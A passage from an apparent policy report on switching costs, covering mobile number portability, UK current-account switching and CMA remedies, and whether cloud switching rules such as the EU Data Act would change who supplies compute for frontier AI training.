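| US mobile, 2003 (Chen and colleagues; Park; Techdirt) | Advertised prices 5.4% lower, or 2.1% without three months of data; larger cuts on larger plans | Three million transfers in about five months, while churn fell | Verizon up 1.3 points, AT&T down 4.2; the effect differed by city |
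| 15 EU countries, 1999–2006 (Cho and colleagues) | At least 4.15% lower | – | – |
| Hong Kong mobile, 1999 (*Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs*) | Lower | – | May rise |
| 52 countries, 2003–2009 (Wei and Zhu; Keller and colleagues) | Lower on average; leaders cut less | Small carriers mainly gained pay-as-you-go customers | Small carriers gained share, but large ones stayed dominant |
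| 178 countries, 2000–2017 (Abolfathi and colleagues) | Revenue per user 16% higher | – | – |
| Uruguay mobile, 2022 (Gandelman and colleagues) | Mobile data cheaper | More customers on contracts | Up by subscribers, down by data traffic |

### Networks, spectrum and new entrants

Portability made it easier for new mobile carriers to win customers, but it did not lower the cost of becoming a carrier or increase the supply of spectrum, the radio frequencies that governments license in limited amounts. A carrier with its own network needs spectrum and masts across the whole area it serves, and it must pay for most of this before it has any customers.

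No new carrier entered the US markets that Chen and colleagues studied, but their data end only seven months after portability began, which is too soon for anyone to have built a network in response. Wei and Zhu followed carriers over six years and concluded that large carriers tended to remain dominant and that portability could not change this.

Toll-free service had far more sellers, with more than 400 companies competing for customers by December 1994, according to a trade magazine that the FCC quoted. But rivals had been selling the service since 1986, so portability did not open the market. Resellers could also buy capacity from AT&T instead of building their own networks. When portability began, AT&T, MCI and Sprint still took 91% of the revenue. Viard attributes the small number of large competitors to the high fixed costs of serving business customers. A company cannot recover most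 of those costs if it leaves the market.

Mergers could also quickly outweigh any change from portability. In October 2004, less than a year after US mobile customers gained the right to keep their numbers, Cingular bought AT&T's former mobile business. In Dallas, where the two had 42% and 18% of customers that year, the merger added about 1,500 points to the concentration index.

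## What happened when bank accounts became easier to switch?

Someone switching banks has more to move than someone switching phone companies, including a salary, bills and perhaps an overdraft. The UK has made switching banks quick, free and reliable, yet fewer than 3% of adults use the official switching service in a year. App-based banks have grown quickly over the same period, mainly because people opened a second account and kept the first.

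### How an account moves

The Current Account Switch Service started in September 2013 and now covers 53 banks and building societies. Pay.UK operates it, along with the UK's main payment systems between banks. *The most popular bank to switch to* (Flanagan, 2026), published by the consumer organisation Which?, describes the steps. The customer applies for an account at the new bank and, once accepted, asks it to switch the old one. The new bank then moves the balance, incoming payments such as a salary, and regular outgoing payments such as rent and utility bills. The customer keeps using the old account until the seventh working day, when the new one takes over and the old one closes.

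A guarantee covers any charges or lost interest if something goes wrong. The service also redirects payments sent to the closed account, such as a salary, to the new one. Redirection lasts 36 months, according to the CMA's *Strategic review of markets remedies* (2026), while the EU's Data Act gives a departing cloud customer as little as 30 days after the move to collect leftover data.

Customers can also move their regular payments and leave the old account open, but then they get neither the guarantee nor the redirection. Only about 1% of switches in the first half of 2026 were done this way.

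Unlike people who switch phone providers, customers who switch banks get a new account number. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks treat customers, considered full account number portability when it reviewed the switching service in 2015. Portability would have required much more work than redirecting payments. The sort code, the first six digits of British account details, identifies the bank, so every bank would have had to change how its systems route payments. Redirection already gave customers most of the same benefit, and neither the FCA nor the CMA, which published its own findings in 2016, required portability.

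The EU's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 is less demanding than the British switching scheme. It requires banks to offer a switching service within each member state that takes about 12 working days, but the old bank does not have to redirect late payments. The UK adopted the directive in regulations that still apply. The FCA told the CMA in 2026 that these regulations do not replicate the British scheme's duties to promote the service and to help overdraft users.

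### A good service that few people use

The Current Account Switch Service works very well by its operator's own measures. It completed 99.3% of switches within seven working days in the second quarter of 2026, and 92% of recent users were satisfied, against a target of 90%. Among people who had just switched, 74% preferred their new account and 2% thought it was worse (Current Account Switch Service, 2026).

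Most people have also heard of the switching service. In mid-2015 it set a target of 75% awareness, and awareness had reached 78% by the third quarter of 2025, according to the Current Account Switch Service (2025). Awareness has since fallen by about a point a quarter to 75%, despite an advertising campaign in early 2026 that reached 98% of the population. The survey asks people whether they have heard of the service by name, which probably inflates the result.

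The number of switches has changed less than one might expect. The annual totals below come from the trade magazine Retail Banker International, except the 2026 figure, which comes from Flanagan. The first row is the 12.4 million switches completed by the end of 2025 minus the later years' totals.

| Period | Switches through the service |
|---|---|
| September 2013 to December 2022 | about 8.7 million, or just over 0.9 million a year |
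| 2023 | 1,457,165 |
| 2024 | 1,190,676 |
| 2025 | 1,054,521 |
| January to September 2026 | 1,019,912 |

About 51 million British adults have a current account, and switches in 2025 equaled 2.1% of that number. The third quarter of 2026 was the busiest since late 2023, with 411,384 switches, and raised the rate for the latest twelve months to 2.7%. That is higher than the under-1% rate the CMA found among UK cloud customers, but bank customers don't have to rewrite software to switch.

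The CMA uses a higher figure for personal account switching, around 6% a year, based on an Ipsos survey. Its 2016 investigation put the rate at around 3%. Surveys also count people who move their money without using the switching service, and perhaps some who have only started using another account. The service's own records show a much smaller rise, with the 2025 total only about an eighth above the yearly average up to 2022. If switching really has doubled, most of the extra moves happened outside the service.

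The switching rate among small businesses has gone from around 4% to around 3%, and the CMA describes it as largely unchanged since 2002. These customers are more like the companies that buy cloud services, and a decade of easier switching has not visibly changed how often they leave.

### Why customers stayed put

The CMA investigated retail banking from 2014 to 2016. More than half of customers had been with the same bank for over ten years and more than a third for over twenty, according to provisional findings reported in PYMNTS's *UK watchdog criticised for allowing bank account con trick to go on*. Some banks with large market shares charged more for worse service, yet customers were leaving them more slowly than the CMA would have expected in a healthy market. These banks resembled the "fat cat" of the theory, except that their customers hardly moved.

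Much of the explanation for low switching had nothing to do with the transfer itself. A current account has no renewal date to prompt the customer to shop around, as the law firm CMS noted in its summary of the findings. Customers found charges hard to compare, especially for overdrafts. Most new businesses opened an account at the bank where the owner already had a personal one. The CMA also thought the switch service was too little known and unfairly mistrusted.

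Many customers also had little money to save by switching, because most British current accounts are free as long as the balance stays above zero. People who rely on overdrafts had more to gain, but a new bank might refuse them the same credit. The CMA therefore required the service's operator to work with banks so that customers get a firm decision on an overdraft before committing to switch.

In *Estimating Switching Costs*, Kim, Kliger and Vale (2003) studied bank loans in Norway, using banks' interest rates and market shares to infer how likely customers were to switch. They estimated an average switching cost of 4.1% of the loan, about a third of the average interest rate, and attributed about a third of an average bank's market share to its existing relationships. Borrowers probably find it harder to switch than depositors, because a new bank lacks the old bank's knowledge of their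 history. Because the estimate comes from data on whole banks, it cannot distinguish customers who stayed because switching was costly from those who stayed out of habit.

### Remedies that customers ignored, and one they used

The CMA's 2016 package combined measures to make switching easier with measures to make customers think about it. Ten years later, several of the latter have little to show:

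- Banks had to publish survey scores of their service quality, online and in branches. Only 13% of people opening a new everyday account used them, against 50% who used price comparison sites, according to research that Barclays cited to the CMA. Most of the banks that gave the CMA data reported a few hundred visits a month to the relevant web pages.
- Banks had to take part in FCA research on prompts that would encourage customers to review their accounts. The programme has been inactive for years.
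- An earlier government scheme, Midata, let customers download their transactions to compare accounts. The CMA's *Retail banking final report appendices 13.1 to 19.1 glossary* recorded that few people did so and suggested that it was difficult to use.

In August 2026 the CMA provisionally decided to drop the first two of these. It proposed to keep the commitments behind the switch service, because switching rates remained low and no other rules would replace them. Pay.UK, Barclays and Lloyds had argued that these commitments were no longer needed. The CMA also proposed to keep a rule that lets former customers obtain up to five years of past transactions. The FCA had warned that people who need this record to apply for a loan might otherwise be afraid to switch.

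Open Banking had a larger effect. The CMA ordered the nine largest banking providers in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to build a common interface through which customers can let other companies read their account data or make payments. For example, a budgeting app can show accounts at several banks on one screen. By July 2026 the system had carried more than a billion payments, according to PYMNTS's *Open Banking Reaches 1 Billion Payment Milestone in the UK* (2026).

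In cloud terms, Open Banking provides interoperability, while the switch service provides something close to portability. Open Banking resembles the Data Act's duty to publish open interfaces, but it went further, because the CMA specified one standard for all nine banks and had a trustee appointed to see the work through. Even so, it was slow. The order dates from 2017, and three of the nine banks had still not finished when the CMA declared the programme substantially complete in January 2023, according to the CMA's *Retail banking market investigation*. Cloud databases differ from one another far more than banks' accounts and payments do, so common standards for them are likely to take longer.

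### What happened to the big banks' share

The four largest banking groups, Lloyds, NatWest, Barclays and HSBC, held roughly three-quarters of personal current accounts in 2010 and about 70% when the CMA investigated. Switching was probably not the main reason for the fall. The European Commission required Lloyds to give up part of its business in return for the state aid it took in the financial crisis, so Lloyds split off several million customers into a separate bank, TSB. TSB opened in September 2013, the same month as the switch service, so a simple before-and-after comparison of concentration would wrongly attribute the effect of the split to the service.

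More recently, app-based banks such as Monzo, Starling and Chase have increased their share of current accounts in Great Britain, from 5% in December 2020 to 18% in December 2025, according to Ipsos figures in Lloyds Banking Group's *Response to the CMA Strategic review of markets remedies* (2026). Lloyds had reason to stress its new rivals because it was arguing for lighter regulation, but the figures come from a survey of around 50,000 adults a year.

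The switch service publishes how many customers each bank gains and loses, so readers can check how much of this growth came through the service. The table shows each group's total net gain or loss for the first half of 2026, across all its brands.

| Bank or group | January to March | April to June | Half-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds, with Halifax and Bank of Scotland | −1,037 | −25,703 | −26,740 |
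| NatWest, with Royal Bank of Scotland and Ulster Bank | −22,910 | +22,820 | −90 |
| Barclays | −20,780 | +21,169 | +389 |
| HSBC | −14,368 | −1,489 | −15,857 |
| **Four largest groups** | **−59,095** | **+16,797** | **−42,298** |
| Monzo | +21,894 | +17,544 | +39,438 |
| Starling | −3,715 | −4,039 | −7,754 |
| Chase | −10,904 | −10,772 | −21,676 |
| **Three app-based banks** | **+7,275** | **+2,733** | **+10,008** |

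The four largest banking groups lost a net total of about 42,000 customers, less than 0.1% of adults with a current account. Three of the best-known app-based banks gained only about 10,000 between them, and two of the three lost customers. Monzo's net gain from switching was only about 0.3% of its more than 14 million customers. At that pace, switching cannot explain how app-based banks more than tripled their share in five years.

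Most switches also cancel out between banks. From January to March, the banks that publish their figures took in about 313,000 customers through switches with the guarantee, but those that grew gained only about 114,000 more than they lost. The rest of the incoming customers replaced ones who left. Nationwide, a building society owned by its members, had the largest net gain, more than 82,000 customers over the half-year.

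### Bonuses, interest rates and mergers

The sudden reversals at Barclays and NatWest suggest that many switchers follow offers. In late 2026, eight providers were paying new customers between £175 (Nationwide) and £300 (Barclays). Flanagan links Nationwide's gains to its bonus and to a further £100 payment to its members. Halifax showed the same pattern during the recovery from the pandemic. It gained 16,684 more switchers than it lost in the quarter when it was offering £100, according to FF News' *Starling Bank continues to attract switchers away from high street banks*. Halifax, whose brand Lloyds is closing, lost more than 20,000 in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

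A £300 bonus for a customer who will pay no monthly fee is an investment that pays off better when customers rarely leave. Banks also try not to pay the same person twice. First Direct, which belongs to HSBC, excludes anyone who has been a customer of either bank at any time since the start of 2018 from its bonus. Theory predicts that introductory offers should shrink as switching gets easier, so large bonuses thirteen years after the switching service began are a sign that customers are still quite loyal, or at least passive.

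Monzo is the main exception, since it rarely offers cash up front. Its gains fit the reasons switchers give for preferring their new account. The most common reason in the second quarter of 2026 was better online or mobile banking, at 46%, ahead of interest at 33%. Some of this looks like the "flight to quality" among American mobile customers after number portability.

Interest rates explain much of the rise and fall in total switches. Switching peaked in 2023, when savings rates were rising, and fell in 2024 and 2025. John Dentry, who manages the service at Pay.UK, called higher savings rates a key driver of switching when it picked up again in early 2026, according to Newswav's *Current account switches jumped by 43% annually in first quarter of 2026* (2026). Rates do not explain all switching, since 313,293 customers still switched in the second quarter of 2024, when rates were steady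 and bonuses only occasional, according to FF News' *The Current Account Switch Service Reaches 1.4 Million Switches* (2024). Bonuses and savings rates both rose in 2026, so we cannot tell from the totals which mattered more.

Mergers move far more customers between banks than switching does. On 1 May 2026 Santander completed its purchase of TSB and became the UK's third-largest bank by personal current account deposits. TSB had around five million customers, about four times as many as the switch service moves in a year. Another large bank has therefore absorbed much of the competition that the break-up of Lloyds created in 2013, and a better switching process would not have prevented it.

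### A second account without leaving the first

Most of the growth of app-based banks came from people who did not leave their old bank. Of the current accounts opened in the year to December 2025, 52% were additional accounts and 26% were switches, according to Ipsos figures cited by Lloyds. NatWest Group's *Strategic Review of CMA Markets Remedies* (2026) reports that half of British adults had some relationship with an app-based bank in 2024, up from 16% in 2018. Lloyds says this habit began after the pandemic, when people opened app-based accounts to get free card payments abroad and found that it took only a few minutes.

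Mobile customers usually have one number and one carrier, so studies of number portability could mostly ignore customers who use two providers at once. In banking, such customers affect how market shares should be read. Suppose ten people all bank with A, and five of them open a second account with B for holiday spending. A's share of accounts falls from 100% to 67%, and the concentration index falls from 10,000 to about 5,560. But all ten salaries still go to A, which has lost little except some card fees, and the index measured by main accounts is still 10,000.

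Something like this seems to have happened, though less starkly. Monzo told the CMA that personal and small-business relationships remain concentrated with the biggest high street banks. Monzo would benefit from stricter rules for those banks, and Lloyds and NatWest would benefit from looser ones. Their claims are still compatible if one side counts the accounts people have and the other counts the accounts they depend on.

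A second account can still put competitive pressure on the first bank. It lets customers try a rival at almost no risk before deciding, which a one-off transfer does not allow. Lloyds says that customers who like their new account often start using it more and move their balances to it, and that some eventually switch completely. Lloyds's share of customers switching in fell from about 30% in 2015 to just under 11% in 2025, while Monzo's rose from 1.4% in 2018 to over 7%.

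Lending to small businesses shows a similar pattern. Newer and specialist banks supplied 60% of it in 2025, up from about 50% in 2017. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank whose research the CMA cites, attributes the fall in concentration to new lenders entering the market. Business customers switched their current accounts barely more often over that period, but they could borrow from a new lender without closing their existing accounts.

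Trying a second provider alongside the first costs more in cloud computing than in banking. A second current account is usually free and takes minutes to open. A company that runs connected services on two clouds needs staff who know both, and it can still be charged for moving data between them, even under the Data Act.

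## Would switching rules move frontier training?

Switching rules would probably have almost no effect on who supplies frontier training. They abolish only the least expensive of the ties between a developer and its supplier, and they do not apply to most frontier contracts. They could do more for smaller developers and for companies that run finished models.

### The cost of moving the data

Suppose a developer keeps 10 petabytes of training data with one provider. That is more than 150 times the text Meta used for Llama 3, so it leaves plenty of room for images and video. At an assumed egress fee of $0.05 a gigabyte, moving all of it costs:

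10,000,000 gigabytes × $0.05 = $500,000

At the CMA's illustrative 7 cents, the bill would be $700,000. A customer this large could probably negotiate the fee down or compress the data first, as Hogg and Bulla point out.

The transfer adds about 0.1% to the cost of a $500 million training run. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to estimate that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) gives projections of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027.

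Even that overstates the fee's relative size, because the final run is a small part of what a developer spends. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $500,000 in less than seven minutes.

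The fee weighs more on smaller runs. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a run as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 25% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $22 million, and moving 10 petabytes of data would add about 2%. Few developers at that scale would have that much data to move.

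### Capacity and commitments

A developer that wants to leave its cloud provider also needs another with chips available. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives the fullest account of what keeps developers with their providers. It draws on internal documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic up to September 2024. In late 2023, developers were waiting months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. One provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts and could not commit to long-term deals.

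The compute shortage has continued. By April 2026, OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora, partly to free computing power, and Anthropic was metering use at peak hours, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Chip rents had risen about 30% by May. A developer that gave up capacity at the old price would therefore have paid about $300 million more to replace each $1 billion of it.

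Developers respond by booking capacity years ahead, which makes switching even harder. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon required it to spend $4 billion over five years. Its current contract requires at least $110 billion over ten years. If Anthropic paid that in equal yearly amounts and left after two years, $88 billion would remain. A 10% penalty on that remainder would be $8.8 billion, or 17,600 times the egress bill. The actual contract is harsher, because Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity.

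The SpaceX deal looks looser. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investment firm's profile of Anthropic, describes a contract worth up to $45 billion that either side can end on 90 days' notice. The value matches $1.25 billion a month for three years. Ninety days is close to the two months' notice in the Data Act, so a frontier developer can sometimes negotiate much of what the law would give it. But SpaceX can also end the contract, and it competes with Anthropic. A developer that trains on a rival's cluster may care more about keeping its supplier than about being free to leave.

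An exclusive contract used to be OpenAI's strongest tie to its cloud provider. Microsoft became its exclusive provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed this in 2023. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right as well, and OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Azure, so a purchase commitment replaced the exclusive contract.

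### Equity and cloud credits

In the partnerships that FTC staff examined, much of the investors' money went back to them as cloud spending. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in its first round and received a cloud commitment of at least $4 billion. Google invested $2.55 billion and received a commitment of at least $3 billion. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. According to another document, the downside was limited because the provider could resell the equipment or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

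Since then, the commitments have outgrown the investments. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic will have to pay most of its Azure commitment from revenue or other investors' money.

The prospect of future investment ties a developer to a cloud provider more strongly than the provider's existing stake. Amazon would still own its Anthropic shares if Anthropic trained every model on Google's chips, so the stake alone does not stop Anthropic from leaving. But FTC staff warned that developers might have to stay with a cloud provider to receive its future investments, and AllMind reports that Amazon's April 2026 deal included $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones.

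Discounts work in a similar way. Some partner discounts were significantly larger than those the providers advertised, although Google already offered the public about 56% off some AI chips for a three-year commitment. A developer that leaves gives up its discount, but a rival that wants a customer this large would probably match it.

### Software written for one kind of chip

Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, and Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, works only with Amazon's. A developer that changes chips must rewrite the software that interacts directly with them. FTC staff did not estimate the cost of this work. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff account for 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. If moving to new chips took a tenth of the staff's time, it would cost roughly $29–49 million for a model that costs $1 billion to develop. The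 tenth is a guess, but even with a much lower figure, the cost would far exceed the egress fee.

Delay may be a bigger burden than wages. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019, and a change to its public code labelled "move to azure" suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. One label is thin evidence, and the later work may have been minor tidying. Still, 17 months is a long time in a field where developers replace their best models within a year.

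The network inside a cluster adds to the work of switching. Developers split a large model across thousands of chips, and the best way to split it depends on how many chips share the fastest links. Google's and Nvidia's systems connect their chips in different patterns, so software tuned for one runs poorly on the other until engineers rework it. Microsoft designed its 2020 supercomputer specifically to train OpenAI's models, and FTC staff thought other developers might find it hard to adapt to if Microsoft ever opened it to them.

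Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer working across chip families. In November 2024 it named AWS its primary training partner and said it would train future models on Amazon's Trainium chips, which its engineers were helping to design. The deal did not lock Anthropic in, although press reports at the time suggested it could, since Amazon did not supply Trainium to other companies' data centres. Less than two years later Anthropic was also renting Nvidia chips from SpaceX and had arranged a five-year lease of more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) describes.

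Anthropic's use of several suppliers is weaker evidence of easy switching than it looks, because the company kept Amazon when it added the others and could afford engineers for each kind of chip. It does show that chip software is a fixed cost, which a developer spending $40 billion a year on computing can pay several times over but one spending $40 million cannot.

The TPU lease also loosened the tie between Google's chips and its cloud. In January 2025, FTC staff wrote that developers could use the chips only through Google's cloud, so leaving that cloud also meant changing chips. The leased TPUs will sit in buildings that Anthropic rents through Fluidstack, a specialist AI cloud.

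The table collects these estimates. They are illustrative and assume a hypothetical developer, except that the termination figure uses the size of Anthropic's Amazon contract.

| Tie | Rough cost of breaking it | What the EU and UK switching rules change |
|---|---|---|
| Moving 10 petabytes of data | $0.5 million | Free for customers they cover |
| Rewriting software for other chips | $29–49 million per $1 billion of development cost | Better documentation at most |
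| Replacing capacity after a 30% rise in rents | $300 million per $1 billion of capacity | Nothing |
| Ending a $110 billion contract after two of its ten years | $8.8 billion at a 10% penalty | Penalties must be proportionate (EU) |
| Future investment from the supplier | Up to $20 billion in Amazon's case | Nothing |

### Does the law reach a training cluster?

The Data Act protects only customers in the EU. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that do most of their training in the United States under contracts with American suppliers, so the Act gives them no rights for that work. A French developer that rented a cluster in Virginia would be protected. It is unclear whether the Act covers a contract signed by an American developer's European subsidiary, because the EU did not define when a multinational counts as a customer "in the Union". Google, Meta and SpaceX train mainly on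 their own machines, so a right to change supplier is of little use to them.

Even a European developer's cluster might not legally be a cloud service. The Act covers on-demand access to a "shared pool" of computing resources that customers can take up and release quickly with little involvement from the provider. Recital 80 describes a pool that serves multiple users from the same equipment. A campus that one developer occupies for years, after months of negotiation, fits that description badly. Leased chips in a developer's own data centre would not count as a cloud service at all, since the Act treats them as the customer's own infrastructure, which a customer can switch to.

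The definition is contested for ordinary services too. According to law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, critics call it unclear and broad, and neither the Commission nor the Council has proposed to fix it.

If a cluster counts, the provider could still claim Article 31's exemption for custom-built services. Size alone would probably not qualify, since fifty thousand standard Nvidia servers on the provider's usual network are just a very large order from the catalogue. Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer, which it built "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI", is a much better candidate. Providers would have a reason to make their clusters more custom-built, but they would gain little, because the charge they could keep is the egress fee.

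Early-termination penalties matter far more, and the Act allows proportionate ones. The Council's draft amendments would state this permission in the articles for every provider. Greenberg Traurig also considers it unsettled whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only move its data while the contract continues. In the second case, the developer could move its 10 petabytes elsewhere but would still owe the $88 billion.

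Courts might measure proportionality by the provider's actual loss, which is the remaining payments minus what it can earn by renting the same chips to someone else. If $10 billion remains and rents have risen by 30%, the provider can rent out the cluster again for $13 billion and loses nothing. If rents have fallen by 40%, it gets $6 billion and loses $4 billion. The penalty would then be lowest in a shortage, when the developer has no other supplier to switch to, and highest in a glut, when it would most like to leave. The Data Act has no equivalent of the US regulator's 1993 "fresh look", which avoided this problem by letting AT&T's customers cancel without penalty for 90 days.

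### The best case for an effect

Supporters of switching rules can point to the half of AI computing that runs finished models. Running a model takes far fewer chips at a time than training one, so many more providers can do it. Lock-in to ordinary cloud services also carries over into AI, because a company that keeps its records and logins on AWS will find it easiest to buy Claude there. A large part of Anthropic's revenue already comes through the three big clouds.

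The rules apply here and could help. They cap charges for parallel-use transfers at cost, so the company could keep its records on AWS and run its models elsewhere. Companies can also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and run them at any provider with suitable chips. The best of these have trailed the leading closed models by only about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Moving one to another provider takes a file transfer and some testing.

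Contracts between cloud providers and developers could undermine the switching rules. FTC staff found that at least one partnership effectively stopped the developer from offering a new model on its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud. Hogg and Bulla worry that cloud providers will bundle models through marketplace discounts and exclusive or priority access. The switching rules do little about either practice.

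Smaller developers could benefit as well. They rent standard services from the catalogue, so the Article 31 exemption would seldom apply to them, and they are too small to negotiate a 90-day exit. Denain and Wu report that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in a year, mostly on rented capacity. A European company of that size would gain something from two months' notice and a limit on penalties. It would gain less from free egress, since moving 10 petabytes would cost about 0.4% of MiniMax's yearly spending.

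The most ambitious argument is that switching rules would leave Amazon, Microsoft and Google with less to spend on AI clusters that rivals struggle to match. The three earn large sums from ordinary cloud customers and spend them on data centres, and prices would fall if those customers could leave easily. Their cloud revenue is about $410 billion a year, including AI services. If prices fell 14% across all of it, as they did on toll-free calls for AT&T's average customer, the three would lose about $57 billion a year. That would be about 7% of the $770 billion that Epoch AI projects the largest cloud companies will spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

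Seven per cent is not negligible, but it is far too high for the existing rules, because it assumes that they work as well as toll-free portability did and apply everywhere. In the UK, a 14% saving on 2024 cloud spending would be about £1.5 billion, or 0.25% of the projected spending. The EU market is several times larger, but the effect on the clusters would still be hard to detect.

### What limits supply

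The usual objection to switching rules is that power, chips and capital determine who can supply frontier compute. In a shortage, that is almost true by arithmetic. If every supplier is full in the hypothetical market with four suppliers whose shares are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, a developer can move from a large supplier to a small one only if another customer makes room, and a waiting customer will take the developer's old place. However many customers move, the shares stay equal to the shares of installed capacity and the concentration index stays at 3,400. Easier switching can change the shares only when there is spare capacity or when it changes who builds capacity.

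Power and chip supply both limit the building of data centres. A gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, but it also needs a large grid connection, permits and equipment that can take years to obtain. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, discussing Anthropic's spread of suppliers, distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is running. Memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit, held back chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

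The reply is weakest on capital, at least for the largest developers. In its study of Anthropic's financing, Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme the company announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy the TPUs and about $15 billion to build data centres at five sites, most of which belong to companies much smaller than the hyperscalers. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

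But the lenders relied on backing from established companies. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the rent on the buildings. Investors charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the part it did not. On the $24 billion in question, that gap comes to $660 million a year, which is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise because the backed investors also get their money first. New suppliers can therefore enter the market, but they depend partly on the credit of established companies.

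This financing means that a strict switching right for frontier clusters could raise concentration. Lenders financed the buildings because tenants had promised years of rent, starting with ten years at Lake Mariner, the site Epoch AI examines most closely. A hyperscaler can build from its own income and find a customer later, but a newcomer usually needs a signed customer first. If developers could leave on two months' notice without a serious penalty, lenders would charge newcomers more or refuse them, and the hyperscalers would gain ground.

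One objection is that long contracts also shut newcomers out by tying up the customers they need, as AT&T was accused of doing in the toll-free market. This objection is weaker here because the two largest buyers keep adding suppliers, and their needs grow much faster than their commitments expire. If that growth stopped, the same contracts would start to look like a barrier.

### Remedies aimed at supply

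Limits on exclusive deals address the FTC staff's main worry, that a cloud provider with a stake in one developer might deny computing power to others or stop its partner from buying elsewhere. OpenAI has added suppliers since Microsoft's exclusivity ended, which suggests that such limits can work, though the chip shortage also pushed it to do so. A ban would come late, since the best-known exclusive contract has already ended. It could also discourage investment, because exclusivity was part of what Microsoft received for building OpenAI a supercomputer when few others would have. The CMA looked into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and closed both inquiries.

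A rule could still usefully cover future deals and the terms that govern where developers sell their models. It would have to target the contracts, because a switching law gives a developer the right to leave its cloud provider but doesn't release it from its promises to its investor.

Public compute means clusters that a government pays for and makes available to researchers or companies. Unlike switching rules, it adds a supplier directly, but it is hard to build at frontier scale. At $38 billion a gigawatt, a $10 billion programme would buy about a quarter of a gigawatt, while OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, while OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. Public clusters of that size help universities and small developers and can train useful specialised models, but they would not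 change who supplies compute for frontier training.

Access to electricity could do more than switching rules. If governments sped up grid connections, or reserved some of them for companies without large data centres, newcomers would enter the market sooner. A general speed-up would help the hyperscalers as much as anyone, so only reserving connections would clearly favour newcomers. Reserving them would be slow, though, and regulators would have to decide who deserves one.

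Access to chips comes closest to the real bottleneck. Governments could require Google and Amazon to let other data centres install their chips. This would end the problem FTC staff described, where a developer that leaves a cloud must abandon its chips as well. Google's lease to Anthropic shows that this is practical. The requirement would also give specialist clouds an alternative to Nvidia and weaken the link between designing chips and renting them out. But TSMC would still make nearly all of these chips, and the requirement would not increase supply, so in a shortage each TPU that went to a newcomer would be one fewer for Google.

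A US version of "fresh look" would be the most direct way to apply switching rules to frontier training. It would briefly let OpenAI and Anthropic get out of hundreds of billions of dollars of minimum payments. Suppliers would have to compete for that business again, but those that had borrowed against the contracts could fail, and the newest would probably be most at risk.

### Likely effects in three markets

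In ordinary cloud services, the rules should bring somewhat lower prices and better terms for customers held back mainly by contracts or transfer fees. Phone number portability is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. Market shares could shift a few points in either direction. If Google is the better alternative for many customers, it will gain share from AWS and Azure, which would lower concentration a little.

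Switching rules look most promising in the market for running finished models. Demand there is growing quickly, several clouds sell the same models, and customers have not yet built years of software around one provider. Rules that make it cheap to use several clouds in parallel could help specialist clouds and open-weight models win customers who would otherwise buy AI wherever they already keep their data. The size of the effect depends on whether regulators also act on bundling and on the terms between clouds and developers. Smaller suppliers would gain income from better access to customers, but they would need a great deal of it to pay for a frontier cluster.

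Switching rules would probably have too small an effect on concentration in frontier training to measure. The law does not cover most of the developers that rent clusters, those that own their clusters have no provider to leave, and the transfer fee is about a thousandth of the cost of a single training run. This would change if a European developer came to need clusters of that size, or if a glut of chips left suppliers with unused capacity. Developers would then have both a reason to move and somewhere to go, and whether they moved would depend on the size of the termination penalty.

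## How does oversight through computing power work?

Tim Hwang drew attention in 2018 to the idea that governments could oversee AI through computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was the first to set it out in full. Its 19 authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI.

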